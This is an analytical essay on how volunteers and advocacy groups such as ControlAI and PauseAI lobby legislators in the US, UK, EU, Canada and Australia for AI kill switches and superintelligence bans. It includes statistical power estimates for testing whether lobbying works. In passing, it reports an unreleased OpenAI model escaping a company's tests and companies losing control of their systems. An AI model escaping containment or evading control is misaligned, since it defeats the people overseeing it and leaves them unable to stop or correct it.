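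In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. The Senate had a different kill switch bill, Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. Kennedy tried to pass it in September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*).

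### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September, the week before Coxon resigned and almost three weeks before they unveiled it. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need the department's approval to deploy an advanced system. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

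Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence more broadly than the name suggests. The definition includes systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system capable of disempowering humanity. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, similar to the treaty volunteers had asked for in April.

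Before PauseCon, Sanders already wanted a pause. On 25 March he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a data centre moratorium. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes it as a pause on AI development to keep humanity safe. Volunteers might have influenced his move from a pause to a ban, but so might the hacks, the companies' own admissions and the coming elections. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now".

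The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) rated it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the sponsors of both bills will have a friendlier Congress if they have to reintroduce them in January. However, President Trump had threatened before the election to veto Democratic legislation.

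### Whom the sponsors credit

None of the four sponsors credits constituents' visits in announcing these bills. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites AI incidents and a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. It also quotes people from five advocacy groups, including Connor Leahy, who had spoken at PauseCon but is quoted here on behalf of ControlAI. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the two sponsors point to companies losing control of their systems and breaking promises to stop.

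The closest thing to credit for the volunteers is a remark by Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who was pushing with Lieu for a House committee on AI. He said AI is consistently among the top issues on voters' minds when he talks to them at home. Those voters could include volunteers, but he described a widespread concern, and most of the people he meets have probably never been to a lobby day.

The sponsors' failure to mention the volunteers is only weak evidence that the volunteers had no influence. An announcement is meant to win support, and a poll of all voters does that better than a story about three visitors. Lieu also had his own reasons to act, since he studied computer science and co-chaired the House's AI task force in the last Congress. The staffer who first proposed the bill would be a better source, if a researcher could ask her when the idea came up and who had been in touch.

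### How many offices a test needs

Random assignment would account for all of these rival explanations. If a lottery decides which offices get a visit, both groups should include similar numbers of friendly offices, and both will read the same news and hear from the same lobbyists. The comparison would also capture a visit's effect if it depended on a later event, for example if a staffer who met a volunteer in April acted faster after the Hugging Face attack in July.

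Congress is too small for this to work well with cosponsorship. Suppose 5% of unvisited offices would cosponsor a bill, and visits double that to 10%. Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (the significance level) and at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real (the power). On a standard bell curve, those choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of offices needed in each group is then approximately

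n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share of unvisited offices that cosponsor and p₂ is the share of visited ones. The bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance, and dividing by the squared difference is what makes small effects so expensive to detect. With 5% and 10%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 431

The test would need about 430 visited offices and 430 unvisited ones, but the House has only 435. If a campaign randomly visited half the House, each group would have about 217 offices. Setting p₂ to 12.5% in the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1094) ÷ 0.075², or about 219 offices per group, so the campaign could reliably detect a rise from 5% only if it reached about 12.5%. If the true rise were from 5% to 10%, the campaign would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it.

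The same approach gives rough figures for other tests.

| Test | Visited offices | Unvisited offices | Smallest rise from 5% with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the House | 217 | 218 | To about 12.5% |
| Half the Senate | 50 | 50 | To about 24% |
| A small lobby day in the House | 30 | 405 | To about 28% |

A small lobby day would therefore have to multiply the cosponsorship rate by more than five for anyone to be confident of detecting its effect. The best briefings in the state experiments raised the rate by about five percentage points.

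Refusals make this worse because researchers have to count every office the lottery chose, including those that wouldn't meet. The offices that say yes are probably friendlier, so counting only those would bias the result. If half the chosen offices refuse and a meeting raises cosponsorship from 5% to 10%, the rate across the whole chosen group rises only to 7.5%. Detecting that takes about 1,470 offices in each group. A refusal rate of half is realistic, since fewer than half the offices in Kalla and Broockman's experiment agreed to meet constituents.

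### Better designs

Researchers could measure a lobby day's effect more finely by scoring each office from 0 to 10 on its speeches, press releases and committee questions about AI over the following three months, without knowing which offices volunteers had visited. If cosponsorship is the only outcome measured, a member who has gone from ignoring AI to asking about it at hearings counts as a failure.

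If those scores had a standard deviation of two points, a test in which volunteers visited half the House offices could detect an average rise of about 0.54 points. Scoring every office before the visits as well would make smaller rises detectable, since much of the variation between offices already exists then. If the earlier and later scores had a correlation of 0.7, the test could detect a rise of about 0.38 points. Scoring offices beforehand would help less if most of them said nothing about AI and scored zero both times, but that is less likely after an election in which AI was a major issue.

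Talking about AI safety commits a legislator to less than a signature does, so a higher score for talk wouldn't prove that a visit had brought a law any closer. Researchers should choose their main measure in advance. If they tested 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold and the visits did nothing, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect.

State legislatures could provide enough members for a test that Congress is too small for. New Hampshire, New York, Michigan and California have 905 state legislators between them, just enough for two groups of 430. Researchers would hold a separate lottery in each chamber to decide whom volunteers visit, compare visited and unvisited members within it, and average the results. Each state would need a similar AI bill, and cosponsorship would have to mean roughly the same thing everywhere. Almost half the legislators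 would come from New Hampshire, where most have no personal staff, so the average might be a poor guide to Congress. Spreading the test across more states would fix that, but it would require volunteers in all of them.

If campaigners dislike leaving half the offices unvisited, they can use the lottery to decide the order of visits instead. Suppose a group had planned to visit 200 offices in 2026, half of them in June and half in late September. On 1 September, researchers could have compared the two halves, since both had been through the same summer of hacks. Every office would still have got a meeting. The comparison would have missed any effect that took longer than three months to appear, and the sample would have been no bigger. Staggering visits suits district meetings better than a national lobby day, when everyone visits on the same date.

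Organisers could randomise the request rather than the visits. Volunteers would visit every office they could, but ask a random half to cosponsor one AI bill and the rest to cosponsor another. If the visits worked, each bill should gain more cosponsors among the offices asked to support it than among the others. This comparison would underestimate the benefit if a good meeting made members more likely to sign both bills, which could easily happen if the bills were similar.

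January 2027 would be a good time to start, because every list of cosponsors will be empty again. A group with volunteers in 120 districts could randomly choose 60 to visit first. If it had scores from before the visits and every office agreed to meet, it could detect an average rise of about 0.7 points on the same 10-point scale. Detecting a smaller effect would take several rounds of visits, or several groups willing to pool their results.

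## Meeting MPs and peers at Westminster

Volunteers in Britain have a better chance than Americans of meeting a legislator in person, but a single British legislator has less power over the law. On most days, the government decides what the House of Commons debates. Party managers called whips tell MPs how to vote, and most MPs obey most of the time, so a government with a secure majority can pass almost any bill it wants and block almost any it dislikes.

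If a volunteer convinces a backbencher, an MP with no post in the government or the opposition leadership, the MP can sign a public statement, propose an amendment to a government bill, apply for a debate that a minister has to answer, or forward the volunteer's letter to the minister responsible and get a written reply. Even a completely convinced backbencher probably can't get a law on AI passed, but these actions all put pressure on ministers, who could if they wanted to.

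Peers, the members of the House of Lords, can do most of the same things, but nobody elects them, so PauseAI's argument that legislators listen because they want to keep their seats doesn't apply. But a volunteer can write to any peer, because peers have no constituents to put first.

### Surgeries, mass lobbies, motions and bills

The easiest place to meet an MP is a constituency surgery, a regular session where the MP sees local people who want help. Most people come about housing, benefits or visas, and appointments are short. A volunteer should have time to explain why she is worried and make one request, but not to go through the science. The nearest American counterpart is an appointment at a district office, where the visitor usually sees an aide. A UK constituency has only about a seventh as many people as a US House district, so each visitor counts for more.

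A mass lobby is the British version of a lobby day. Constituents without an appointment can go to Parliament's Central Lobby and fill in a card asking for their MP, which is roughly like dropping in at a congressional office. PauseAI UK has drawn its biggest crowds to marches and conferences rather than to mass lobbies.

An early day motion is a short statement that MPs can sign. It formally proposes a debate, but the Commons almost never holds one. It resembles a non-binding resolution in Congress, which members can cosponsor, but a resolution has some chance of reaching a vote. In August 2026 the Labour MP Richard Burgon signed a motion calling for a moratorium on new AI data centres, and UK Parliament (2026) lists 20 signatures on it. By convention, ministers don't sign these motions, so even a popular one shows only what backbenchers think.

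A private member's bill is a bill from an MP or peer who is not a minister. Every bill in Congress comes from an individual member, so the closest American equivalent is an ordinary bill. The Commons usually sets aside only 13 Fridays in a session for private members' bills, and MPs who do well in a ballot go first. An MP can also introduce a bill under the Ten Minute Rule by making a short speech for it, but according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business, a bill without a high place in the queue is unlikely to get any further.

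A private member's bill that the Commons has no time to debate can still advance at the end of a Friday if nobody objects. Hansard, Parliament's official record, shows MPs shouting "Object" at one bill after another, on subjects including animal shelters and pet microchips. Each was put off to another Friday. Since a single objection can delay a bill, a volunteer whose MP promises to support one has reason to ask what else the MP will do.

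### ControlAI's 125 signatories

ControlAI has run the best-documented campaign on superintelligence at Westminster, and it relies mainly on paid briefings. An assessment that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum says the group knew no British politicians when it began contacting them in December 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed its statement. They were 93 members of the Westminster Parliament, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

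ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then, including one with the Prime Minister's office. Most began with an email to someone who had never heard of the group. García Martínez first looked for politicians who were already interested in AI, but this was slow, and writing to the others worked better than she expected. MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. She thinks this is partly why MPs and peers found a 45-minute briefing useful.

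In the early months, about one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met signed its statement. The later figure is about 48.5%, but it counts only people who weren't already supporters when the meeting began, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. If the later figure covers the whole campaign, either the success rate after the first 70 or so briefings was around 60%, or some people briefed early on signed later. The pitch may have improved, and signing also becomes easier once dozens of colleagues have done so.

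The meetings can't account for all 125 signatures. At a success rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78, so about 47 people signed in some other way. ControlAI's own emails probably won some of them, and colleagues who had already signed may have won others. Dividing 125 signatories by 160 meetings would therefore greatly overstate how persuasive the briefings were.

The statement was also easier to sign than its reputation suggests. It mentions extinction only to report what Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said about it. Its own claim is that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation" on the most powerful AI. Labour had made that promise before winning the 2024 election, so a Labour MP could sign without asking her party for anything new. Signing still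 takes more nerve than joining a parliamentary group, but much less than defying the whips.

### Debates and the kill switch amendment

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. Lord Fairfax secured the first, on 8 January, and feared there might be only about five years left to protect humanity from extinction (Hansard, 2026). In the second, on 29 January, peers debated an international moratorium, and Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support. Hansard (2026) also records a peer in that debate citing the committee that proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos, long before scientists could do the research it restricted. The limit is a good precedent for legislating early, but a laboratory had much less to gain from breaking it than a company would have from building superintelligence.

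Peers can also question ministers directly. On 3 February Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, asked when superintelligence might arrive and how it would affect the country. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). Campaigners can quote such a reply in later meetings, although it doesn't commit the government to act. By July, Fortune (2026) was describing Berger as leading the campaign through ControlAI, a group that had started without insiders.

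The most ambitious result was NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled it on 18 March after the group helped him draft it. Eleven other MPs added their names: seven from Labour, two from the Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let ministers make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The press called it a kill switch, though a government that didn't want the power could choose not to make the regulations. The amendment also covers only AI systems that are available to many people in the UK or to essential services. Ministers might therefore not be able to use the power against an unreleased model that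 escaped from a company's tests, as an OpenAI model did in July.

NC12 would also require a report to Parliament every six months on what could cause an AI emergency, including the development of superintelligence. This may be its most useful part for campaigners, because ministers would have to return to the subject even if nothing had gone wrong.

The Commons considered NC12 alongside a long list of other proposals on 16 June. The opening speeches in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) are about attacks on retailers and carmakers, dependence on American cloud companies, and Chinese components. A backbencher can get an amendment onto the agenda fairly easily, but must then compete for attention with everyone else who has done the same, and the amendment will normally fail if the government opposes it.

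### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it was among the fastest and most efficient. The table covers ControlAI and the six campaigns that also counted members of parliaments. "Staff" means the estimated number of full-time workers dealing with politicians, and the yearly rates are simple averages.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Per year | Staff |
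|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 signed its statement | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 backed its bill | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs signed | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs signed an early day motion | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 |
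| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 signed open letters | 3 years | 17 | None paid |
| Results UK (global poverty) | 375 joined parliamentary groups | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |

The other two campaigns counted pledges from different groups. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign got 1,152 local councillors to sign a pledge in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters.

ControlAI's lead mostly disappears if we count only MPs. It signed up about 46, or 35 a year. Zero Hour signed up 192 over five and a half years, also 35 a year, and the People's Pledge signed up 87 in a single year. Even this comparison may favour ControlAI, because a campaign usually signs up the most sympathetic people first. A fair comparison would use only Zero Hour's first 16 months.

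The claim about efficiency is no better supported. ControlAI won about 31 supporters a year for each of its three parliamentary staff. Zero Hour won 45 per worker if it had one such worker, or 22 if it had two. ControlAI employed between 9 and 15 people in total, and some of the other employees presumably helped by writing materials and dealing with the press.

The assessment also has an obvious conflict of interest. It was written by members of the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. The assessment discloses this and publishes its figures so outsiders can check them, but several of its judgments favour ControlAI. For example, it makes no allowance for existing public opinion when crediting the group, although a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI found that 79% of people in the UK wanted an AI regulator.

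All eight comparison campaigns were well known and relatively successful, which is unfair to ControlAI in one respect because it sets a high standard for collecting names. But without failed campaigns, the comparison can't show how often a long list of names leads to a law. The campaigns' requests also differ too much to compare directly. Signing an early day motion is easier than publicly backing a specific bill, and joining one of Results UK's parliamentary groups may show little more than an interest in poverty abroad.

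The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. AI was in the news throughout the campaign, and some of these politicians might have spoken up anyway. ControlAI was writing to strangers, so it could easily have tested this by choosing at random whom to contact first.

Such a test would likely still have shown some effect, because dozens of MPs and peers probably would not have signed a statement about superintelligence without being asked.

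Two of the other campaigns changed the law or the constitution, and both had far more public support. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in May 2005, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. Almost two-thirds of MPs signed its early day motion. Eighteen months after the launch, the government announced a climate change bill, which became law in 2008. The motion had no legal force, but it showed ministers that a bill would pass easily. The Conservative leader, David Cameron, had also called for one, so Labour was under pressure from a rival party as well as its own backbenchers.

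The People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union when 61% of the public already wanted one. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their whips to vote for a referendum. They lost heavily, but Cameron, by then prime minister, promised one 15 months later. Backbenchers can evidently change a government's policy without winning a vote if ministers fear losing control of their party. Superintelligence has not yet divided a British party in that way.

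### What volunteers added

ControlAI also asks its supporters to write to politicians. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK, and the UK subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. lgonza says the emails directly won five to ten signatories, or one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

Few of the emails led to a signature, but each took very little time. If supporters spent a minute on each, they spent between 17 and 33 hours per signatory, compared with about 55 working hours for ControlAI's parliamentary staff, who each gained 31 signatories a year. This comparison leaves out the staff time needed to build the email tools, and the estimate of five to ten signatories is too rough to show that emails are the better method. Still, there is no reason to dismiss emails, which may also have helped ControlAI get some of its meetings.

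PauseAI UK is closer to a volunteer organisation, though it has paid staff and costs about £100,000 a year to run. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by 63 politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but press coverage of the original failure may have too, and Google may have planned to give early access anyway.

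Asking backbenchers to sign a letter to a company is a clever tactic because the whips have little reason to object and the company can act without waiting for Parliament. Signing can also lead to further involvement. On 10 December 2025, several of the MPs who had signed spoke in a debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed. The group sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. According to Hansard (2025), the MP who opened the debate thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping him prepare.

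Few campaigners get public credit as clear as PauseAI UK did for helping an MP speak in a Westminster Hall debate. The MP was already willing to speak, so this was easier than persuading a reluctant one. Westminster Hall is a second debating chamber, where MPs question a minister but don't vote on laws.

PauseAI UK has also asked for cyberattacks that use AI in new ways to be reported to the AI Security Institute. An amendment the Commons considered on 16 June would have required very similar reporting, with technical details passed on within 72 hours. The group had been contacting MPs about the idea, but others could easily have thought of it too.

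There is much less evidence about ordinary constituents' meetings. PauseAI UK encourages its local groups to see their MPs, preferably in person and with as many members as possible, but it hasn't published a count of these meetings. It hopes eventually to have 20 volunteers in each constituency, or 13,000 in total. Its largest march, organised with a group concerned about AI's existing harms, drew about 300 people in February 2026.

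The closest British experiment tested letters to local councillors. In *Who Listens to the Grass Roots?* (2012), Liz Richardson and Peter John worked with community groups and randomly varied how much good information their letters contained. The better-informed letters made no clear difference to how councillors responded, which fits the American evidence that constituents needn't master the technical arguments. But the letters were about local matters, and an MP who must defend a position on superintelligence may need more information than a councillor deciding whether to help a neighbourhood group.

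### Sobel's superintelligence bill

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it as a Ten Minute Rule motion. ControlAI had drafted the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would ban AI that could seriously damage national security because it could override or evade the people in charge. The bill would also monitor and restrict work that might lead to such systems, and offenders could face large fines or prison. Ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control".

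The definition avoids arguments about how intelligent a machine must be, but a regulator would have to judge what a system could do before anyone had built it. The restrictions on earlier stages of development would therefore matter most, and companies would probably fight hardest over them.

The government had already decided against the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day of Sobel's speech that ministers had not ruled out narrower measures on national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the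 civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

The letter is better evidence of commitment than ControlAI's original statement, because it supports a specific ban that the government opposes. It has about three-quarters as many signatures as the statement had from Westminster in May. If mostly the same people signed both, ControlAI kept much of its support when it asked for something harder, which suggests that politicians had thought about the statement before signing it.

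The bill's second reading, its first full debate in the Commons, was due on 13 November. UK Parliament's agenda for that Friday lists 22 private members' bills, 13 of them from the Conservative MP for Christchurch, but not Sobel's. Even if his bill had been included, it would have had little chance of a proper debate so far down the list.

Ministers have nonetheless changed their tone. In July, when a peer asked about legislation on AI, the minister emphasised a bill to make regulation better for growth (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Burnham warned senior MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He wanted countries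 to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

ControlAI's supporters had been asking for international action, but events had given Burnham plenty of other reasons to make his speech. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan to ask what the government had learned from the attack on Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. The letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), doesn't mention a campaign. The attack gave MPs something specific to ask about, though the briefings may have made more of them ready to ask such questions.

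Burnham's principle is also much vaguer than a ban. Nearly every AI company could agree that humans should stay in control and still carry on as before, because each believes it can control what it builds. A volunteer who sees her MP before the G20 presidency begins could ask him to write to Burnham and ask whether the principle would stop a company from building a system it couldn't prove it could shut down.

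## Meeting legislators in Brussels, Ottawa and Canberra

A volunteer in Lyon shares 81 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) with the rest of France, whereas a British volunteer has one MP. EU countries elect MEPs by proportional representation, which gives each party seats roughly in line with its share of the vote, and most treat the whole country as one constituency. The volunteer in Lyon can still write to MEPs as a voter, but none of them has a particular duty to meet her.

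In France, Germany and Spain, parties fix the order of their candidates and voters choose only a party. An MEP who wants another term there needs her party to place her high on the list, so ten worried voters can do little to help or hurt her. Italians and Czechs can vote for particular candidates within a party, and Irish voters rank individual candidates in one of three regions. MEPs from those three countries therefore have more reason to remember a visitor, though this is an inference from how they keep their seats, not a result from experiments with real visits.

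### Whom to see in Brussels, and when

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. Parliament can ask for one, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. Once it proposes a law, a parliamentary committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate with the rapporteur. Ministers from the national governments agree their own position in the Council. Representatives of all three institutions then settle the text in private meetings called trilogues. Most of the bargaining is over by the time all 720 MEPs vote.

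| Stage | Whom to meet | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Before a proposal | Commission officials, or an MEP willing to question them | A new law, or a subject for it to cover |
| Committee work | The rapporteur, shadow rapporteurs or their assistants | A specific amendment, before the committee's deadline |
| Trilogues | The national ministry responsible, through a national MP if necessary | The government's support for Parliament's amendment |
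| After the law passes | MEPs who monitor how the Commission applies it | Questions about enforcement |

The committee stage is probably the best time for a volunteer to seek changes to a proposed law, because the few people who control the text are still writing it. The rapporteur will usually come from another country, but the volunteer's own MEP can introduce her to a shadow rapporteur from his political group. He can also propose an amendment himself, as any MEP may in committee.

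Legislators' aides are worth meeting too. ASEF's *AE4AI Network’s GOV Working Group Presents AI Governance Call to Action* (2025) describes a visit by a network of AI specialists to two MEPs and to Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a third, Axel Voss. Zenner had worked on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and an aide with that experience may know a law better than most of the members who vote on it.

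### PauseAI in the European Parliament

PauseAI held PauseCon Brussels from 21 to 23 February 2026, seven weeks before the American conference. It had planned the event for December, but several speakers and attendees couldn't come so close to Christmas, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. Moving the date also allowed PauseAI to secure Stuart Russell, a prominent AI scientist at Berkeley. The weekend's workshops covered campaign strategy, communications and community organising. On the Monday, volunteers attended a conference inside the Parliament and then demonstrated outside.

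PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports around 100 people at the demonstration. It doesn't give the conference's attendance or name its host, although outside groups normally need an MEP to sponsor an event in the building. It quotes four MEPs: Ondřej Kolář from Czechia, Saskia Bricmont from Belgium, Brando Benifei from Italy and Victor Negrescu from Romania, one of the Parliament's vice-presidents.

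Benifei was probably the most useful of the four, because he had helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Act. He agreed that loss of control was a real threat. He also argued that the act's code of practice could cover AI systems that companies use internally, which gives volunteers something specific to follow up. Bricmont said that political momentum was "gathering towards a moratorium on AI development", but that describes other people's intentions and doesn't commit her to any action.

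PauseAI published three demands for the day, the first of which was that the EU start negotiations on a global treaty pausing frontier AI. MEPs can't start those negotiations. The Commission would have to recommend them and the Council authorise them, while Parliament could pass a non-binding resolution in favour and vote on the finished agreement. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the conference that Europe has leverage because AI chips depend on machines made by the Dutch company ASML. The chips do depend on those machines, but the Dutch government licenses their export, so a Dutch volunteer who wants to use that leverage should start with her national parliament.

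At the time, MEPs had an AI law to work on, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to amend the AI Act. The European Parliament's working group on the act had discussed it with the head of the Commission's AI Office, and it became law in July 2026. PauseAI did not mention it in any of its three demands. Asking MEPs to amend it would have been much less ambitious than asking for a treaty, but the MEPs in the room could have acted on that request.

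The organisers say that several attendees have since met with their own MEPs, but they don't say how many or what resulted. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered to invite the leading AI companies to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). She spoke days after the heads of those companies had themselves called for a slowdown, which explains her offer better than a conference seven months earlier does.

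### One employee in Ottawa

Canada elects each MP from a single district, called a riding, with about 120,000 people on average. As in Britain, party discipline is strong and the government controls most legislation. MPs' offices still care whether people live in the riding, and MyParliament.ca's *How to Contact Your MP* tells people to include their full name and address so that staff can confirm they are constituents. Senators, by contrast, are chosen by prime ministers and keep their seats until they turn 75.

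ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, more than a quarter of the 448 seats in Parliament. Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who used to work at the Quebec institute Mila, leads this work and briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026 alone. In March he was still the group's only employee in Canada. Canadian legislators seem at least as willing as British ones to meet an expert they don't know.

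ControlAI (2026) says in its results summary that its work "led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence" in the Canadian Parliament, but the dates support a weaker claim. The ethics committee adopted the motion for its study, which covers the challenges of AI and its regulation in general, on 17 September 2025 (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). Around the start of 2026, ControlAI had briefed only about 50 lawmakers in Canada and Germany combined, so at least 70 of the Canadian briefings came later. Malo Bourgon of MIRI had already testified by the time of those briefings, as had Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who appeared on 1 December according to the House of Commons record.

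ControlAI more likely influenced which witnesses the committees heard. Parties suggest witnesses for a study, so persuading one committee member can be enough to get superintelligence discussed. In February the ethics committee heard from Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and from the Montreal researcher David Krueger, according to openparliament.ca. In April a witness told a Senate committee that Canada must ban superintelligence, according to The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026). ControlAI, a small operation, has itself testified to four committees.

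Constituents seem to have played little part in Canada. ControlAI offers Canadians local chapters to join and a tool for writing to their MPs, but the 160,000 constituent messages it counts all went to American and British lawmakers. It reports no meetings between Canadian volunteers and their MPs. Some of the people Buteau briefed may have received letters from worried constituents, and García Martínez thinks such letters made the subject more salient to British MPs. Still, the Canadian case is mainly evidence about briefings by paid advocates.

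Party decisions also explain many of the signatures on ControlAI's Canadian statement. The *Campaign Statement* calls for Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime prohibiting superintelligence. In a forum comment, abramdemski, who talks with Buteau regularly, put the number of supporters at 33. But Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs. The party won 22 seats in 2025, so it probably accounts for most of the total. The other names include Liberals and Conservatives, and two of the Liberals, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, are former cabinet ministers.

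The government has moved more cautiously. When someone at a conference asked the AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether AI poses an existential risk, he replied, "We take all the risks seriously". Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a global "technology stability board", and in September Canada joined 19 other countries in calling for stronger oversight of AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* that the bill the government introduced in June is about chatbots. Carney's proposal could owe something to the briefings, or equally to Yoshua Bengio, who lives in Montreal and has been warning Canadian politicians for years.

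Committee reports will be a better test than the number of hearings. The Commons industry committee finished taking evidence on AI in June and planned to report in the autumn, according to Giuliani (2026). The Senate of Canada's social affairs committee is due to complete its study by 31 December 2026. If the reports recommend a ban on superintelligence, ministers will have to decide what to say about it.

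Canadian volunteers could easily organise a lobby day of their own. In February 2026 the Canadian Health Coalition, which campaigns for public health care, brought supporters to Ottawa for three days after teaching them to research their MPs and set up meetings. *FPSLRA*, a lobbying guide from the public-sector union PSAC, recommends teams of three with at least one person from the MP's riding. Buteau could brief an MP first, and such a team could visit a few weeks later to show that somebody in the riding agrees with Buteau.

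### The Australian log

Australia's House of Representatives has 150 members, each representing one district. Its Senate uses proportional representation, with twelve senators for each state and two for each of two territories. One of these territories, the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), contains Canberra and also has its own assembly of 25 members.

PauseAI Australia, run by two volunteer co-directors, publishes a log of its activities. The log lists three private meetings between July 2025 and April 2026 with legislators: Laura Nuttall, Caitlin Tough and Deborah Morris. All three sit in the Australian Capital Territory's assembly, which runs schools and hospitals but cannot make treaties. The group relies on members to report their meetings, so the log probably misses some.

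The volunteers reached federal politicians mostly by email or by asking questions at public events. In November 2025 one of them asked David Pocock, an independent senator for the ACT, to sign the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence, and he agreed. The group credits that question and its emails with prompting five politicians to sign. In February 2026 a volunteer asked Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, at his book event whether researchers' predictions of existential risk meant that AI development needed red lines, and he said yes.

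Public questions are a good substitute for meetings because a politician in front of an audience has to answer, while a staffer can just promise to pass a message on. The volunteers also have both answers on video. However, it is easy to agree with a polite stranger in a bookshop, and Pocock needed little persuading. He had sat on a Senate committee on AI in 2024, and Australians for AI Safety (2024) reported that he was already unhappy about the lack of a permanent AI safety institute.

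The best-documented result came from the local assembly. A volunteer contacted Mark Parton, one of its members, about OpenAI's admission that its ChatGPT Agent could help novices develop biological weapons, and Parton raised it with a minister at a budget hearing. Volunteers elsewhere can rarely show such a clear link between one contact and a dated question on the record.

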